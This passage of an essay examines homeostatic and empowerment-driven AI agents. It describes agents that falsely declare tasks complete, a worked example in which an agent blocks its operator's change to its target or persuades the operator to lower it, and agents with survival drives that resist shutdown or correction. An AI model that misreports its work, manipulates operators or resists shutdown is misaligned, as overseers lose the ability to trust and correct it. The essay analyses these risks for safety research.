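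Agents can also stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for a set number of distinct, valid items, such as files from software repositories, and checked the count with an external program. Agents submitted duplicates or declared the work complete when it wasn't. A controller that tracked verified progress succeeded in 69–78% of retrieval tasks and eliminated duplicate submissions. On another kind of task, a controller that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time in settings where the standard controllers never succeeded.

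Like a thermostat, these controllers reliably compare the present state with the target, which a prompt alone does not do. The BioBlue results are therefore weak evidence against homeostatic designs, because the models had only a description of a set-point. They are better evidence that writing "keep this at 10" in a prompt doesn't turn a language model into a homeostatic system. A separate program that measured the quantity and blocked further increases would probably prevent the overshooting, but only for the quantity it measured.

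Making agents better at keeping to a goal has safety drawbacks too, because a controller that keeps an agent on its task would do so even if the task were harmful. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long periods currently limits the risk from deceptive or manipulative agents.

### Changing the set-point or switching the agent off

Pihlakas expects homeostatic AI to be easy to correct, much as a thermostat is easy to reset. The agent is designed on the assumption that its set-points may change, so it has little reason to plan indefinitely around the present ones. Once it has met its targets, it has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new ones.

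Whether this works depends on which target the agent uses to judge future outcomes. Suppose it has 100 paperclips and a target of 100, and its operator plans to lower the target to 40 tomorrow and remove the other 60 paperclips. The agent would lose 50 points on its other needs by blocking the change. If it judges tomorrow by today's target, accepting the change means missing by 60 and losing 3,600 points, so it does better to block the operator. If it judges tomorrow by whatever target is then in force, it loses nothing by accepting the change, so it does better to accept.

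The second rule is clearly better here, but it gives the agent an incentive to get its target changed. An agent stuck at 70 paperclips with a target of 100 loses 900 points, but it would lose none if it persuaded its operator that 70 is enough. Pihlakas says that agents should neither resist changes to their targets nor bring them about, and that the details still need to be worked out and tested. One suggestion is to include being agreeable and not harming the operators among the agent's needs, while still letting it offer honest counterarguments.

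A thermostat avoids both problems because it predicts nothing about its dial. This lack of foresight, much more than its set-point, makes it easy to correct. An AI that forecasts well enough to prevent errors may also forecast that somebody is about to change its target.

Shutdown raises a similar difficulty for homeostatic agents. If an agent heats a room in January and forecasts that the room will cool without heating, it has a reason to stay on even when the room is at 20 degrees. An agent that has delivered its paperclips lacks this reason, since nothing gets worse while it is off. People may have the same reason to keep the heating agent on, and Pihlakas notes the risk that a system becomes too important to shut down. The proposed remedy is to make shutdown gradual, so the command means something closer to "do less".

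### AI without goals, or AI with needs

Another way to avoid these problems would be to build AI without goals of its own. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, which would explain and predict events but not act to bring them about. It would have no set-point to maintain and no goal that staying on would serve.

Building a predictor that has no goal may be easier than keeping people from using it to pursue one. Somebody could write a program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the action most likely to raise a company's profits, then carried out that action. The predictor would still have no goal, but the predictor and program together would pursue profit, just as a language model in a loop pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers would also face commercial pressure to do this, because many customers want the work done, not just a description of how to do it.

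Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, recommend nearly the opposite. They would make artificial agents vulnerable and mortal, so that damage could impair their sensors, motors and decision-making, and there would be some states they could not leave. They expect such agents to learn to care for themselves and eventually for others.

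The link between survival and care is *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence the range of states it can reach. In the simplest case, where the result of every action is certain, it is the logarithm of the number of different results. An agent that can get to any of eight rooms has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while one locked in a single room or switched off has 0. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent should maximise its empowerment to survive long in an unpredictable world. Other agents can expand or limit its options, so it will often benefit from keeping them able to act, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

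Empowerment, however, has no set-point. An agent that maximises its control over the future to stay alive is what critics of homeostatic agents warn about in the first half of their dilemma. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that agents which restrict others for short-term gain often damage their own prospects. That seems plausible when the agents depend on one another, but a very capable AI might not depend on people for long.

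They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about actions they can't undo, such as breaking a jar. This should make an agent careful with whatever keeps its own options open, but it gives less protection to things that only people need.

The cited experiments offer mixed support. In one, two agents both had to stay within their limits to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition didn't help it, and they helped only when their own drive included the partner's distance from its set-points. This shows that a homeostatic agent can look after another, but only after a designer has made the other's needs part of its own. In a second experiment, an agent gave up some of its freedom of movement to let a "pet" move more, without an explicit goal of helping it. That is closer to what the theory predicts, though the designers had again included the pet's states in what the agent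 represented.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share priorities with people. They don't test this comparison. Masumori and Ikegami's experiments with language models and poison can't settle it either, because the experiments didn't separate survival from completing the task.

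Restarting such agents routinely might make them less likely to resist shutdown. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a state as final only if the agent's own model of the world contains no way to continue from it. An agent that expected to be switched back on would therefore have less reason to resist a temporary shutdown. But routine restarts would also remove much of the mortality that is supposed to make the agent care.
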